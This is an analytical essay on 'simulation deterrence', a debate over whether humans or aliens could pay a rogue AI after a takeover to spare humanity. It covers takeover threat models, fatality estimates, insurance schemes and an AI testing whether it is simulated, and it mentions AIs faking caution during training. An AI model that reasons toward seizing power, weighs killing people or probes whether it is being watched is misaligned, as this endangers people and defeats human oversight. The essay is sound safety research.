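The AI also has to decide how much its simulated copies matter compared with the one in base reality. In 2010, Wei Dai suggested that people should think of themselves as all of their copies at once and choose for all of them, rather than assign a probability to being in a simulation. Someone who cared mostly about far-reaching consequences could then act almost as if the copy in base reality were the only one.

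Fifteen years later, he wrote that influencing the multiverse through his simulated copies had become about as important to him as influencing it through his real ones. He now thought there were probably universes with far more computing power than this one, and so more simulations containing him. He had also thought of more reasons to run such simulations, including acausal trade, curiosity about aliens, research on superintelligences, collecting philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism. He felt he had been lucky in ways that seemed more likely in a simulation, and he thought humanity was handling AI so badly that trying to influence base reality seemed less worthwhile. In practice, he mostly writes with possible simulators in mind as an extra audience. When another commenter asked how anyone could reason about such things, he agreed that it was very difficult and said this was only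 his best guess.

An AI's view could shift just as much. Let w be the weight it gives to what happens through its simulated copies, with 1 − w for base reality, and let h be the share of that simulated weight in which the simulators reward kindness to humans. If no simulator rewards the opposite, it should comply when

w·h·R > (1 − w)·c.

An AI offered ten planets for one would refuse if it gave its simulated copies 1% of the weight, even if every simulator were human. It would comply if it gave them about half the weight, Wei Dai's later figure, and h were above 10%. But most of the motives he lists give a simulator no particular reason to reward kindness, so an AI that adopted his reasons would probably also lower its estimate of h. If it put h at 5%, the survivors would have to offer more than 20 planets.

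## What sparing humanity costs and who could afford it

Most of the examples so far have assumed that a rogue AI gives up one planet by sparing the Earth, which is very little to an AI that expects to own billions of galaxies. But the AI has to start on Earth, and leaving people alive there could delay or endanger everything it does later.

### The cost of a late start

An AI with no regard for human life might do best to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave the planet uninhabitable. If it leaves room for people, or builds its factories on Mars, its probes will probably leave later. Because the universe is expanding, probes that leave later can reach fewer galaxies. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one five-billionth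 of the reachable universe. Matolcsi's original reward of ten planets is worth far less than three galaxies, so it is much too small for an AI that cares about the delay.

The AI could lose more if aliens are expanding toward the Earth, because they would take whatever it did not reach first. Matolcsi reasoned that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, they would already have conquered the Earth. He concluded that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of what it could otherwise reach. Simple geometry suggests a slightly larger loss, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the volume. If both sides set out now at nearly the speed of light, they meet 50 million light years from the Earth, and each year the AI delays brings that border half a light year closer. Matolcsi's figure is close enough for what follows, and Greenblatt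 uses it too.

Some AIs would not mind the delay. Matolcsi thought a sensible AI would want to solve its own alignment problem before launching probes it might lose control of. If it needs years to think anyway, sparing people in the meantime may delay it very little. It also might not care about losing a few stars at the edge of its territory.

Habryka thought the AI would lose much more by sparing humanity. He accepted that an AI whose victory was already certain might not lose much by leaving people alive, though still too much for the deal to be worth it. But an AI that has only just taken over cannot be certain of keeping power. During each extra year it spends getting off the Earth, people might build a hostile AI, an asteroid might hit, or something else might remove it from power.

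Even a small risk of this kind outweighs the delay, because an AI that is defeated loses everything. If sparing people raises its chance of defeat by one in a thousand, the AI loses a thousandth of its expected resources, as much as it would from 100,000 years of delay at Matolcsi's rate. Neither he nor Habryka gave a figure for this risk. Matolcsi agreed that the takeover itself might be very violent, but he could not see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help the AI win. Once the AI can stop people from building a rival, they probably pose little danger to it.

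When the AI would lose resources by sparing humanity also matters. People often mention the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which a mature AI could use. Shlegeris pointed out that the AI does not have to give this up until late, when it may be able to predict whether anyone will compensate it. If nobody will, it can kill everyone then. But most of the expected loss comes earlier, as Greenblatt replied. The AI could avoid much of it by killing everyone right away and keeping scans of their brains, and he thought running the scans later would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe's resources. But he noted that people obviously don't want this.

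### What the winners would have to pay

The earlier condition for compliance shows how much a surviving civilization has to offer. Let c now be what the AI loses by sparing people, as a share of the universe it could reach, and let s be the winners' total payment, as a share of a universe of the same size. As before, p is the chance that humans keep control and f is the chance that they follow through. An AI with linear values should then spare people when

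s > c(1 − p)/(p·f).

If c is 10⁻⁸, as Matolcsi estimates, and the winners are certain to keep their promise, so that f is 1, then a one in ten chance of humans winning means s has to exceed 9 × 10⁻⁸, or about one part in 11 million. Matolcsi thought that enough people care about their own survival to raise one part in ten million quite easily, and Greenblatt's guess at the right total was about the same. If the chance of winning is one in a billion, s has to exceed about 10, which is impossible because the winners have only one universe.

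When p is small, the required share is close to c/(p·f), so no share is large enough once p·f falls below c. The table gives the smallest sufficient share for three values of c, again with f equal to 1. These values of c correspond to a year of delay by Ord's figure, a year of delay by Matolcsi's upper bound, and an added one-in-a-thousand risk of defeat.

| Chance that humans win (p) | c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | c = 10⁻⁸ | c = 10⁻³ |
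|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% | 1% | Impossible |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

If Habryka's risk is as high as one in a thousand, the winners have to give up nearly 1% of everything even when humans had a fair chance. A small minority of willing people could no longer provide that much on their own. If the AI's only loss is a short delay, the winners have enough to make the deal over a very wide range of chances, and the argument depends on how low p could really be.

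It also matters when the AI works out p. One commenter argued that an AI would have to study humans before concluding that they had almost no chance, but that Matolcsi's scheme requires it to commit before it has learned that much. Habryka answered that superintelligences trading with one another can take as long as they like to figure things out.

### Seventy-five lucky breaks

Soares thought p might be far lower than people's estimates of their own chances suggest. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Each branch has a weight, which corresponds to what physicists would ordinarily call the probability of that outcome. If a quantum coin lands heads here, it lands tails in another branch of equal weight. On this view, the people who survive and the people who die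 are equally real, and the survivors can try to bargain for the others' survival. How much they can offer depends on their share of the total weight.

This share can differ greatly from anyone's confidence that humanity will succeed. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody has looked. Someone could reasonably give heads a 50% chance, but if they toss the coin in a million branches, it will land the same way in all of them. Soares thinks that humanity's prospects are similar. Perhaps people can muddle through to aligned AI, or perhaps they are far from capable of it. Someone who doesn't know which is true might give humanity a 20% chance, but in either case nearly all the branches that start from today may end the same way.

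Each independent event with even odds that must turn out well for humanity halves the weight of the branches where humanity wins. With 75 such events, those branches have only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Soares picked 75 because at about that point, winners who gave away their entire universe would struggle to get the losers a single star in exchange. He did not mean it as an estimate, and guessed that if people die in an AI takeover, the versions of them who survive in other branches have even less weight.

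Part of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. Soares had written about branches that split at the last minute, which Matolcsi took to mean the last 60 seconds. Soares had left the timescale open on purpose, because the answer depends on it. He thought people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming have almost no chance of being rescued by surviving versions of themselves. If the branches split 50 years ago, he thought 75 lucky breaks would very likely be enough, because they could change who was born. For branches that split in 2024, he guessed that 75 would not be enough if the Earth really was doomed, but said he had not thought about it in detail.

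Matolcsi thought it very unlikely that, even over five years, all the paths to success together had a chance below 2⁻⁷⁵. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, for example, or the president of El Salvador might be persuaded to legalize experiments on designer babies. He also saw no reason to count only paths that start from the present. The people who succeed might have split off from our history 200 years ago, as long as they are similar enough to people today that his writing the proposal is evidence that one of them would carry it out.

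### If one person's work matters

Matolcsi's more personal objection concerned Soares's own career. Soares works on AI safety, so he presumably thinks his work might make a difference. But quantum events determined that his parents had him instead of another child. If all the quantum luck of the last 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's career could not have changed it by more than that either. In that case, Matolcsi argued, Soares would do better to buy malaria bed nets, which save a fairly predictable number of lives.

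Soares replied that he would expect luck to matter much more over 50 years, so Matolcsi shortened the period to one year. A researcher as important as Soares has perhaps a one in a thousand chance each year of dying, falling seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal. Many others lose a few weeks to minor illnesses. A lucky branch should therefore contain at least several more days of work by important researchers than an average one. If all the luck in a year hardly changes the outcome, neither do those extra days, and a full year of Soares's work would improve humanity's chances by less than a billionth of a billionth.

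Greenblatt put numbers on the same idea. He supposed that without Soares, the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. If a single even-odds event 35 years ago decided whether someone like Soares was born, then one lucky break can improve humanity's chances by one in ten billion, and 75 can improve them by at least as much. For branches that split ten years ago, Greenblatt supposed that ten lucky breaks could keep Soares from falling ill and give him an extra week of work. Over a 20-year career, that week would be worth about one in ten trillion, still a billion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt added that even if one branch in ten billion survived, the winners would be in a bad position to trade. The table is consistent with this, since with c at 10⁻⁸ they would have to give up about 100 universes.

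The argument shows that nobody who thinks their own work matters can consistently put the average p as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. But Soares was mostly writing about p if the Earth is doomed. Someone might think it equally likely that half of all branches succeed and that almost none do. Their average p is then about a quarter, and their work can matter a great deal in the hopeful case, but in the doomed case the winners still could not offer enough in exchange for a star. Greenblatt admitted that he had averaged over worlds where Soares's work helps and worlds where it does not. Soares made the same point in his own defense, saying that his choices get their meaning from the worlds where survival depends on them.

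Which of the two values matters depends on how much the AI knows. If it must decide while it still considers both cases equally likely, an offer of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ is enough, because it might be dealing with the rich winners of the hopeful case. If it has already worked out that humans never had a chance, it knows human winners have almost nothing to offer it.

Another commenter suggested that safety work, like voting, could be worthwhile because many people acting together can matter even if one person cannot. Matolcsi had anticipated a version of this reply, in which Soares might say that his choices are correlated with those of similar people in worlds where the outcome really could go either way. But if their choices are linked that closely to his, Matolcsi saw no reason why they could not also insure one another.

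### The survivors' other dead

Branches that split off earlier contain more winners, but Soares expected less help from them than one might expect from the number of winners alone, because people there are less like the ones who died and so may care less about them. He mentioned a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat. The friend lost and was sorry that a different person, in the other branch, would get to eat it. If people find it hard to identify even with a copy who differs by one coin toss, they may not identify much with people whose branch split off decades ago.

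Distant winners also have many more doomed populations to consider. A civilization that split off five years ago might want to save mainly its own people's counterparts, while one that split off centuries ago might be willing to save anyone but would have to divide the resources it offers among an enormous number of failures. Matolcsi replied that these winners have many branches too, so what matters is the ratio of failures to successes. That ratio is the (1 − p)/p in the formula for s. A large number of failures is therefore a problem only if successes are rare in comparison.

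Soares considered a case in which only one branch in a billion contains a civilization like dath ilan, the much more competent version of Earth in Yudkowsky's fiction. Each of these civilizations picks one doomed civilization at random and spends a millionth of its resources on it. A doomed civilization's AI can then expect to receive an average of 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe. By Soares's threshold of about 4 × 10²² stars per universe, that is some 40 million stars, more than enough to compensate the AI for sparing one planet. But it is only a ten-millionth of Matolcsi's upper bound on what the AI would lose from a year of delay.

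The two also disagreed about how much humans today could contribute to such a rescue. Matolcsi argued that if people here decide to hand over resources when they win, this is evidence that others will too, so in a sense they help to save themselves. Soares compared them to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child deserves very little of the credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers like dath ilan but rejected it for branches that still contain most of the same people, whose decisions should be closely linked to decisions made here.

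### Insuring strangers

Humans might not have to rely on other humans for insurance. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt proposes that civilizations insure one another, and most of them would be alien. Each would set aside a small share of its future resources, perhaps a thousandth, to compensate the AIs of members that failed. For such a pool, p is the share of all members that survive, so it need not be tiny even if human branches almost never survive.

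Matolcsi had included something similar in his original plan. He wanted survivors to simulate Earths less coordinated than their own, so that a rogue AI would suspect better versions of humanity existed elsewhere. He later described this as successful civilizations bailing out less competent ones. Greenblatt agreed that it could work as insurance, using predictions instead of simulations.

The pool only works if members contribute even after learning that they are safe. Greenblatt compared this to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she pays a large sum to anyone who would have given her a small sum on tails. A UDT agent that sees tails hands over the small sum because that policy looked best before the toss. In Greenblatt's version, the bet depends on the twentieth digit of pi, which anyone could look up. He thought agents should still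 be willing to take the bet without looking.

Soares considered competence much harder to ignore than a digit of pi, because it is closely tied to how a civilization thinks. He thought an agent should agree to ignore a fact only if it gets more in return than the fact is worth to it. He compared the insurance to a contract that is void if the customer reads the fine print. A civilization smart enough to survive would be right to suspect that the others were trying to cheat it, and would probably find a better way to insure itself. James Faville, another commenter, replied that the aligned AI built by a successful civilization would make the decision, rather than the civilization itself. He argued that because the AI's reasoning does not depend on how competent its makers were, it could ignore their competence as easily as a digit of pi. Faville put the chance of humanity surviving through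 some kind of insurance at about 30%, assuming that every option that required giving up less had failed.

Greenblatt also denied that anyone would be fleeced. He asked Soares to imagine only civilizations that look about as competent as humanity does now. Even if alignment turned out to be very hard, Greenblatt thought that more than one in a thousand of them should survive. With p at 0.001 and c at 10⁻⁸, each survivor would have to give up about one part in 100,000 of its resources, the most that signatories of Nelson's Open Promise agreed to give up. Greenblatt's own estimates were more optimistic. He put the chance of a takeover at 35%, and thought that even in the worst tenth of cases about 30% of such civilizations would survive.

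Soares's main worry was that the pool's members would all fail together. If alignment is easy, most civilizations manage it and few need help. If it is so hard that only a dath ilan could do it, nearly everyone in a pool of civilizations like humanity fails, and hardly anyone is left to help. Civilizations in the easy case could in principle help those in the hard case, but they would have to give resources to AIs that could exist only if the underlying facts about building AI were different. Soares thought a pool of aliens similar to humanity would do little better than a pool of all the branches of human history since about 12,000 years ago.

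He expected premiums to be high for other reasons too. In his summary of the deal, each survivor gives a millionth of its resources, one member in a thousand survives, and distance, transaction fees and outbidding others who want something from the AI reduce the payment by another factor of a thousand. That leaves a trillionth of a universe for each failed member. This would buy many planets, but Matolcsi's year of delay loses the AI 10,000 times as much. To cover that loss, each survivor would have to give 1% of its resources.

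A competent civilization might also find better insurance by focusing on its own particular risks. Soares imagined one with a few rebels who have a small chance of launching an AI too early. Its leaders could study the rebels, work out what their AI would want and make a deal with that AI. He thought there were many such opportunities, and that they would use up the resources set aside for insurance before any went to rescuing strangers. Even survivors who did want to help might recreate a dead civilization in their own simulation, without giving the AI anything.

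Greenblatt gave a cautious estimate of what charity and insurance together might provide. If evolved life controls 1% of all resources and uses a millionth of that to save others from extermination, the total is one hundred-millionth of all resources, about what he thought an AI would need. Soares was willing to suppose that evolved life wins 1% of the time, but he doubted that it would use a millionth of its resources on strangers rather than on its own relatives. Greenblatt partly agreed, and said that the case for using resources to save one's own civilization was clearer.

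If the AI is offered too little, it does not have to reject the deal entirely. Soares suggested that it might toss quantum coins and spare people in only a tiny fraction of branches, in proportion to what it received.

### What Soares conceded

Any rescuer also has to know which AI to reward, which Soares thought might be nearly impossible. He compared the problem to gas that starts in one corner of a box and spreads out. It is easy to describe a plausible later arrangement of the particles, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backward. Similarly, survivors could easily imagine a plausible extinct civilization, but very few of those they imagined would have had any significant probability under the laws of physics.

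He measured the difficulty in bits, each of which halves the chance that a payment reaches an AI that really exists. He guessed that even after spending a star's worth of resources on the search, a distant branch of humanity would still be at least 50 bits short. If only one such branch in a billion survived, that would add another 30 bits, and the survivors could not buy even one star. He thought they might well be 1,000 bits short.

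Matolcsi answered that the survivors don't have to identify anyone, as long as the AI cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose half of all civilizations align their AI, and each of those simulates two takeovers. A young AI that knows only this should be two-thirds sure that it is simulated. It then learns details about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the name of the person who built it. If it cannot tell which details physics would really have produced, it should consider each one equally likely in a real or a simulated world, and so remain two-thirds sure. Turchin made the same point about resurrecting the dead. A random file would almost certainly produce the wrong person, but if people in every branch tried it, each person produced would be someone that people in another branch were trying to resurrect.

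Matolcsi proposed a bet, to be decided by a panel of judges. They never placed it, because Matolcsi convinced Soares of two points while they were working out the terms. The first was that the simulators' guesses need not be more spread out than reality in any way that matters. The simulators could look for aliens in their own part of the universe who were about to launch a rogue AI, and use those as their sample. The second was that AIs should accept the simulators' offer even if the guesses are very spread out, as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs' values do not differ predictably from those of real ones. AIs in general then end up with more of the universe, and each can expect a larger share.

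Soares therefore withdrew his argument that the survivors' inability to single out real AIs would ruin the trade, calling it "straightforwardly incorrect". He kept his doubts about how many human branches survive and about the insurance pool. He also still thought the scheme amounted to selling people to aliens in the AI's own universe. Simulators who hide from an AI and give it two stars for leaving one star to its makers could instead show themselves, buy the makers for one star and give the makers the other. The result would be the same without any simulation.

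Soares expected such buyers to have strange plans for the people they bought. Humans who imagine rescuing aliens seldom make it a condition that the aliens would have done the same for them, which suggested to him that rescuers would act more on whim than on any agreement. But he conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share who would act out of obligation was vanishingly small. Matolcsi still wanted survivors to run some simulations as well as buy real aliens' freedom, so that an AI that never met friendly aliens would still have a reason to behave well.

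Later, dxu, who had also answered Schwarz about blackmail, challenged the argument that had changed Soares's mind. If simulators draw from a huge range of plausible histories, most of their simulated worlds match no real branch. An ideal reasoner that knew all of physics could recognize its own world as one that physics produces and that no simulator happened to copy exactly, so it would know that it was not in a simulation. dxu acknowledged that this requires telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do, but thought the ideal case was still the right guide.

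Soares agreed that, in practice, even a superintelligence would find it hard to fool another about whether its world was real. If nobody could, he said, simulators would have much less to bargain with, except where they posed as part of the world of real aliens nearby. He thought this mostly didn't matter, because he had ended up with the case of nearby aliens anyway. It matters more for Matolcsi, who wants to influence AIs with no such aliens around and so needs them to commit themselves before they are smart enough to check whether their world is real.

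## How little a deterred AI would give up

Suppose the survivors keep their promise, a rogue AI with linear values believes them, and no rival simulator offers it more. The AI may then spare people, but it will never give up more than it expects to receive in return. At best, people would probably keep the Earth while the AI took almost everything else.

### Why a linear AI concedes so little

In Soares's dialogue about bargaining with a superintelligence, the interlocutor at first hopes humans will get half the reachable universe. Humans would use their half to run many copies of a paperclip maximizer and reward the generous copies with paperclips. The AI could not tell whether it was the original or a copy, so it might hand over half the universe to be safe.

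Soares compares the two choices by how many paperclips they produce. If the AI keeps everything, humans never have the resources to run any copies, so the AI must be the original, and it makes one universe's worth of paperclips. If it hands over half, it is probably a copy, but the total is still only half a universe's worth plus whatever humans add. If they add 1% of the universe, the total is 0.51 universes' worth instead of 1, so the AI keeps everything.

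A bigger reward would not change the AI's decision. If the AI hands over a share h of the universe and gets back a share r, it ends up with 1 − h + r. Humans have only what the AI gave them, so r cannot be larger than h. If they return everything, the AI only breaks even, and they have nothing left. Running more copies doesn't help either, because humans would have to divide the same r among them.

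Matolcsi avoids this problem by taking the reward from worlds where humans won without the AI's help, but there is still a ceiling. Let p again be the chance that humans keep control, f the chance that they follow through and s their total payment, as a share of a universe. Rearranging the earlier payment condition gives the largest share c that a linear AI will concede:

c < s·p·f/(1 − p).

Suppose humans have a one-in-ten chance of winning and are certain to keep their promise. If they give up one part in ten million of their universe, a share Matolcsi thought they could easily set aside, the AI will concede at most one part in 90 million of its own. Even if they gave up their whole universe, the AI would concede at most a ninth of its own.

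If humans had an even chance of winning, they could get half of the AI's universe only by giving up at least half of their own. They would then have about half a universe whoever won, instead of all or nothing. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, an early talk based mostly on work by Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon pointed out that such a split is attractive because most people would rather have half for certain than toss a coin for the whole. An AI with linear values doesn't mind the gamble, so it will agree to the split but won't give up any of its expected share to get it. The split therefore makes humans less likely to lose everything, but doesn't increase the share of the universe they get on average.

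### Half a universe, a star or a few kilograms

The concessions people have discussed differ enormously in size. Soares estimates that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. The last two rows of the table follow from his figure if one compares masses.

| Concession | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Half the universe | 0.5 |
| A star system | 10⁻²⁴ |
| The Earth | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
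| A few kilograms of computing matter | 10⁻⁵⁴ |

The figure for the Earth covers only the planet's matter. An AI that spares the people there also starts its expansion later, and it loses far more from that delay.

The interlocutor eventually asks for only a single star system, and doubts that the AI could be sure enough of getting nothing in return to refuse to risk even 10⁻²⁴ of the universe. Soares thinks it could. He estimates that it would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, and a superintelligence could use a whole star's resources to study humans. He was discussing people who decide whether to release a boxed AI, not survivors who can watch what a copy does. Even so, the AI could make a great many paperclips from a star system, so somebody has to offer it more than that in expectation.

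Soares conceded that his numbers might be wrong and that the AI might give people a few kilograms of "computronium", matter that computes as efficiently as possible. He did not expect them to enjoy it, because they would have to tell the AI what they wanted in terms it could not misread. He imagined a simulated world that grants every wish at once and soon drives most people mad.

Matolcsi thinks this is mainly a problem for people who ask for the best possible future. In his scheme, the AI has to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it learned during training to predict what human raters would like. He wants the AI to leave people alive and free, which is much easier to describe than an ideal world. A modest request therefore has the further advantage that the AI is more likely to understand it.

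### AIs that can have enough

The ceiling on concessions applies to linear values. More generally, let u(w) be how much an AI values having a share w of the universe, R the reward and q its credence that it is in a simulation. Assume that a simulated AI gets nothing if it refuses. The AI should then concede c when

q·u(R) > (1 − q)·[u(1) − u(1 − c)].

With linear values, the term in square brackets is c, so the reward limits how much the AI would concede. With satiable values, u barely rises once the AI has enough, so the term stays close to zero until c is nearly everything. Such an AI might give away almost the whole universe for a small reward.

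Salamon described an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If that many copies fit in a trillionth of the universe, the AI prefers getting a trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting all of it. If the maximum would fill the universe, the 10% chance is a hundred billion times better. If the maximum is much higher than that, the AI may care mainly about the remote chance that strange physics gives it vastly more resources. Salamon thought this AI might be cautious too, because owning ten times as much of the universe would not make it ten times better at physics experiments.

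Matolcsi hoped that an AI that wants only to survive, protect its reward signal or finish some bounded task would give people nearly the whole universe. It would build a successor aligned with humanity, except that the successor would be guaranteed to protect the original AI and leave it room for its task, and then hand over power to it. Matolcsi thought this was a very small thing to ask, since the AI would achieve its goals almost as well under the successor as by ruling the universe itself.

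Matolcsi agreed with Greenblatt that this part of his proposal would probably fail, because other simulators would bid for the same windfall. It also works only on an AI that does not follow updateless decision theory (UDT). He kept it in case the AI that takes over is the right kind, which he did not think was extremely unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would ever have enough. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another supplement to their book, they note that a diver with faulty equipment fights for air but doesn't stockpile oxygen at home, whereas someone who wants to improve the world can always do more. A person who wants both is insatiable overall, and so is an AI if even one of its many goals is insatiable. Uncertainty can also make an AI insatiable. An AI that wants only to paint a particular car red could use any amount of resources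 to make sure that the car is red and to defend it against anyone who might paint it blue.

This shows that such an AI would always prefer to have more, but not how much it would risk to get more. Suppose survival makes up 99.9% of what an AI cares about, and its share of the universe makes up the remaining 0.1%. The AI is insatiable by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, yet it would give away its whole share of the universe to raise its chance of survival by just over 0.1 percentage points. Even the owner of the red car should give up a distant galaxy if keeping the galaxy put the car in greater danger.

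Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that an AI with modest needs may kill people incidentally. Many humans care about chimpanzees, but others want land and timber, and both species of chimpanzee are endangered. An AI that wants only a few solar systems will still start on Earth, and may ruin it. This is a good reason to expect deaths from an AI that has no incentive to spare people, but simulation deterrence is meant to provide that incentive.

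### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

Recent work on bargaining with AIs mostly concerns AIs that have not yet taken over, but some of it puts numbers on how much they might give up. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and will have nothing if it fails. With linear values, it will try unless people offer it more than half the universe. Now suppose instead that its utility from w dollars is

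u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which never rises above 1 however rich the AI becomes. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay, an offer of about $394 is enough. A much less cautious AI, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, would want about $3.94 million. Either way, the AI gives up an even chance of ruling the universe for less than many companies spend on computing in a day.

These offers work only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An AI that is almost sure of winning will refuse, and a rogue AI that believes it has already won has no reason to take the money. But simulation deterrence could make it doubt that it has won. Suppose a simulated AI gets nothing if it refuses. If the more cautious AI keeps everything, its utility is 1 in base reality and 0 in a simulation. If it keeps $2,000 and gives away the rest, its utility is about 0.999999998 in both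 cases. It should therefore give away the rest if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is more than about two in a billion. This assumes that giving up power wouldn't make it less safe. If doing so carried a 1% chance of losing the $2,000 as well, the AI would need to think there was about a 1% chance that it was simulated.

An AI like this would also be harder for rival simulators to win over. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that such an AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from someone else. A rival simulator could gain almost nothing by offering more, so it would have to be more believable than the human survivors.

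It is uncertain whether developers can create such an AI. They can train it on small gambles but not on real opportunities to take over the world, and an AI with ambitions could fake its caution during training. But in early experiments, the caution that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. Thornley and MacAskill also argue that a reflective AI would have no obvious reason to abandon this utility function. Some cautious agents start accepting gambles when many copies of them face the same choice independently, because the group can expect to come out ahead. With this function, a gamble that one copy would decline remains bad for any number of copies.

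Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers wishes an AI may already have, such as a high score at the end of each task. Developers could give the AI that score every time unless they caught it undermining human control. An AI with only such wishes would attempt a takeover only if it were more confident of succeeding than of continuing to get what it wanted from developers.

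An AI may have both modest goals, which take few resources to satisfy, and ambitious ones. Once its modest goals are satisfied, it acts mainly on the ambitious ones. In the post's simplified example, 90% of what an AI wants is modest and 10% is ambitious. Once it has the 90%, it acts almost entirely on the rest, though it remains very anxious not to get caught. The same could happen in Matolcsi's simulations. If copies that refuse still get a server to run on, an AI that wants both survival and paperclips is sure of surviving, so it may bargain as if it wanted only paperclips.

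Redwood Research does not expect this method to restrain a vastly superhuman AI unless the AI is already mostly aligned. There is also little evidence so far of what current models want. In the post's two attempts to find out what reward Claude Opus 4.6 would accept, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of them, it reluctantly settled for a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task.

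### Deaths during the takeover

An AI that intends to spare humanity may still kill many people while taking power. Matolcsi's penalty for deaths would do little to prevent this, since even a slightly better chance of winning the universe is worth far more to a linear AI than ten planets. He thought the AI would probably not attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that his scheme would not stop it from using nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win.

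In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it reasonably likely that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, though "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". In 2025, Greenblatt gave a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all living people will die on average, with a 25% chance that nobody survives. His estimate counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone very different without their consent.

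| Cause | Average share of people it kills | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% | 5% |
| A desire to kill or alter people | No figure (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion does not kill everyone, so the rows do not simply add up.

Greenblatt uses "industrial expansion" to mean, for example, the AI's factories boiling the oceans or the AI taking the planet apart for material. A small reward could prevent these deaths, because the AI would lose little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks preventing deaths from other causes would take a much stronger motive. Even if rewards prevented every death from industrial expansion, his remaining figures imply that nearly 30% of people would die.

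An AI with only a small incentive might also try to keep people alive using as few resources as possible. Greenblatt estimates that it could preserve the Earth with less than a billionth of its resources. It would give up less by moving people into a shelter and boiling the oceans, and still less, perhaps a trillionth, by keeping people only as uploads. Matolcsi proposes a lower reward for uploads partly to make the better treatment worthwhile for the AI.

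Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disagreed about how violent a takeover would be. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so it would benefit from releasing a deadly virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. An AI would not need a population to rule over, as the leaders of human coups usually do.

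Greenblatt replied that coups are often surprisingly bloodless because bloodshed doesn't help the people who lead them. An AI that gains power gradually might provoke a stronger response by killing people early, and might have little reason to kill them once it has won. He agreed that weaker AIs are more likely to kill. This is a problem for simulation deterrence because the promised reward is too small to stop a weak AI from killing for power, even though a weak AI should also find it hardest to rule out that it is in a simulation. Greenblatt also thought mass deaths were more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, because only one of them has to benefit from killing.

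### How much of the hope rests on trade

Greenblatt first put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, because it might care about them a little or somebody might compensate it. In the comments, he later gave a 35% chance that the AI would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough of a reason, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more for something else. Without trade, the chance of a sufficient motive would therefore fall to about a third.

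The 75% covers payments from aliens as well as from humans who won, and Greenblatt considered it unclear how simulations would work out. He had also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%. One reader of the original Redwood Research post was far more pessimistic, giving 1% to trade with human survivors in other branches of history and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

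Another reader objected that even an AI that cares about people a little might give them nothing, because a billionth of the universe could still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a small share of its resources however many it had. He said that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The objection is right about an AI with purely linear values, which will spare people only if it gets something in return.

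Buyers may not want the same thing as the people they save. One commenter expected some bidders to prefer humans in stasis to humans who had lived for millions of years under an AI's rule. Other bidders might want humans for a kind of zoo. Scans would let the AI wait and sell to the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt thought it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people would consider nearly as bad as death.

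### What a spared Earth is worth

If Matolcsi's bargain works as he intends, people keep the Earth and are free to have children and improve their world. But the AI stays in control permanently, and nobody can take the rest of the universe back from it.

Matolcsi considered this prospect a strong argument against claiming a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone. He wanted people either to stop making that claim or to explain where his argument went wrong. Greenblatt agreed, and thought arguments like this should make people with ordinary moral views somewhat less worried about an AI takeover.

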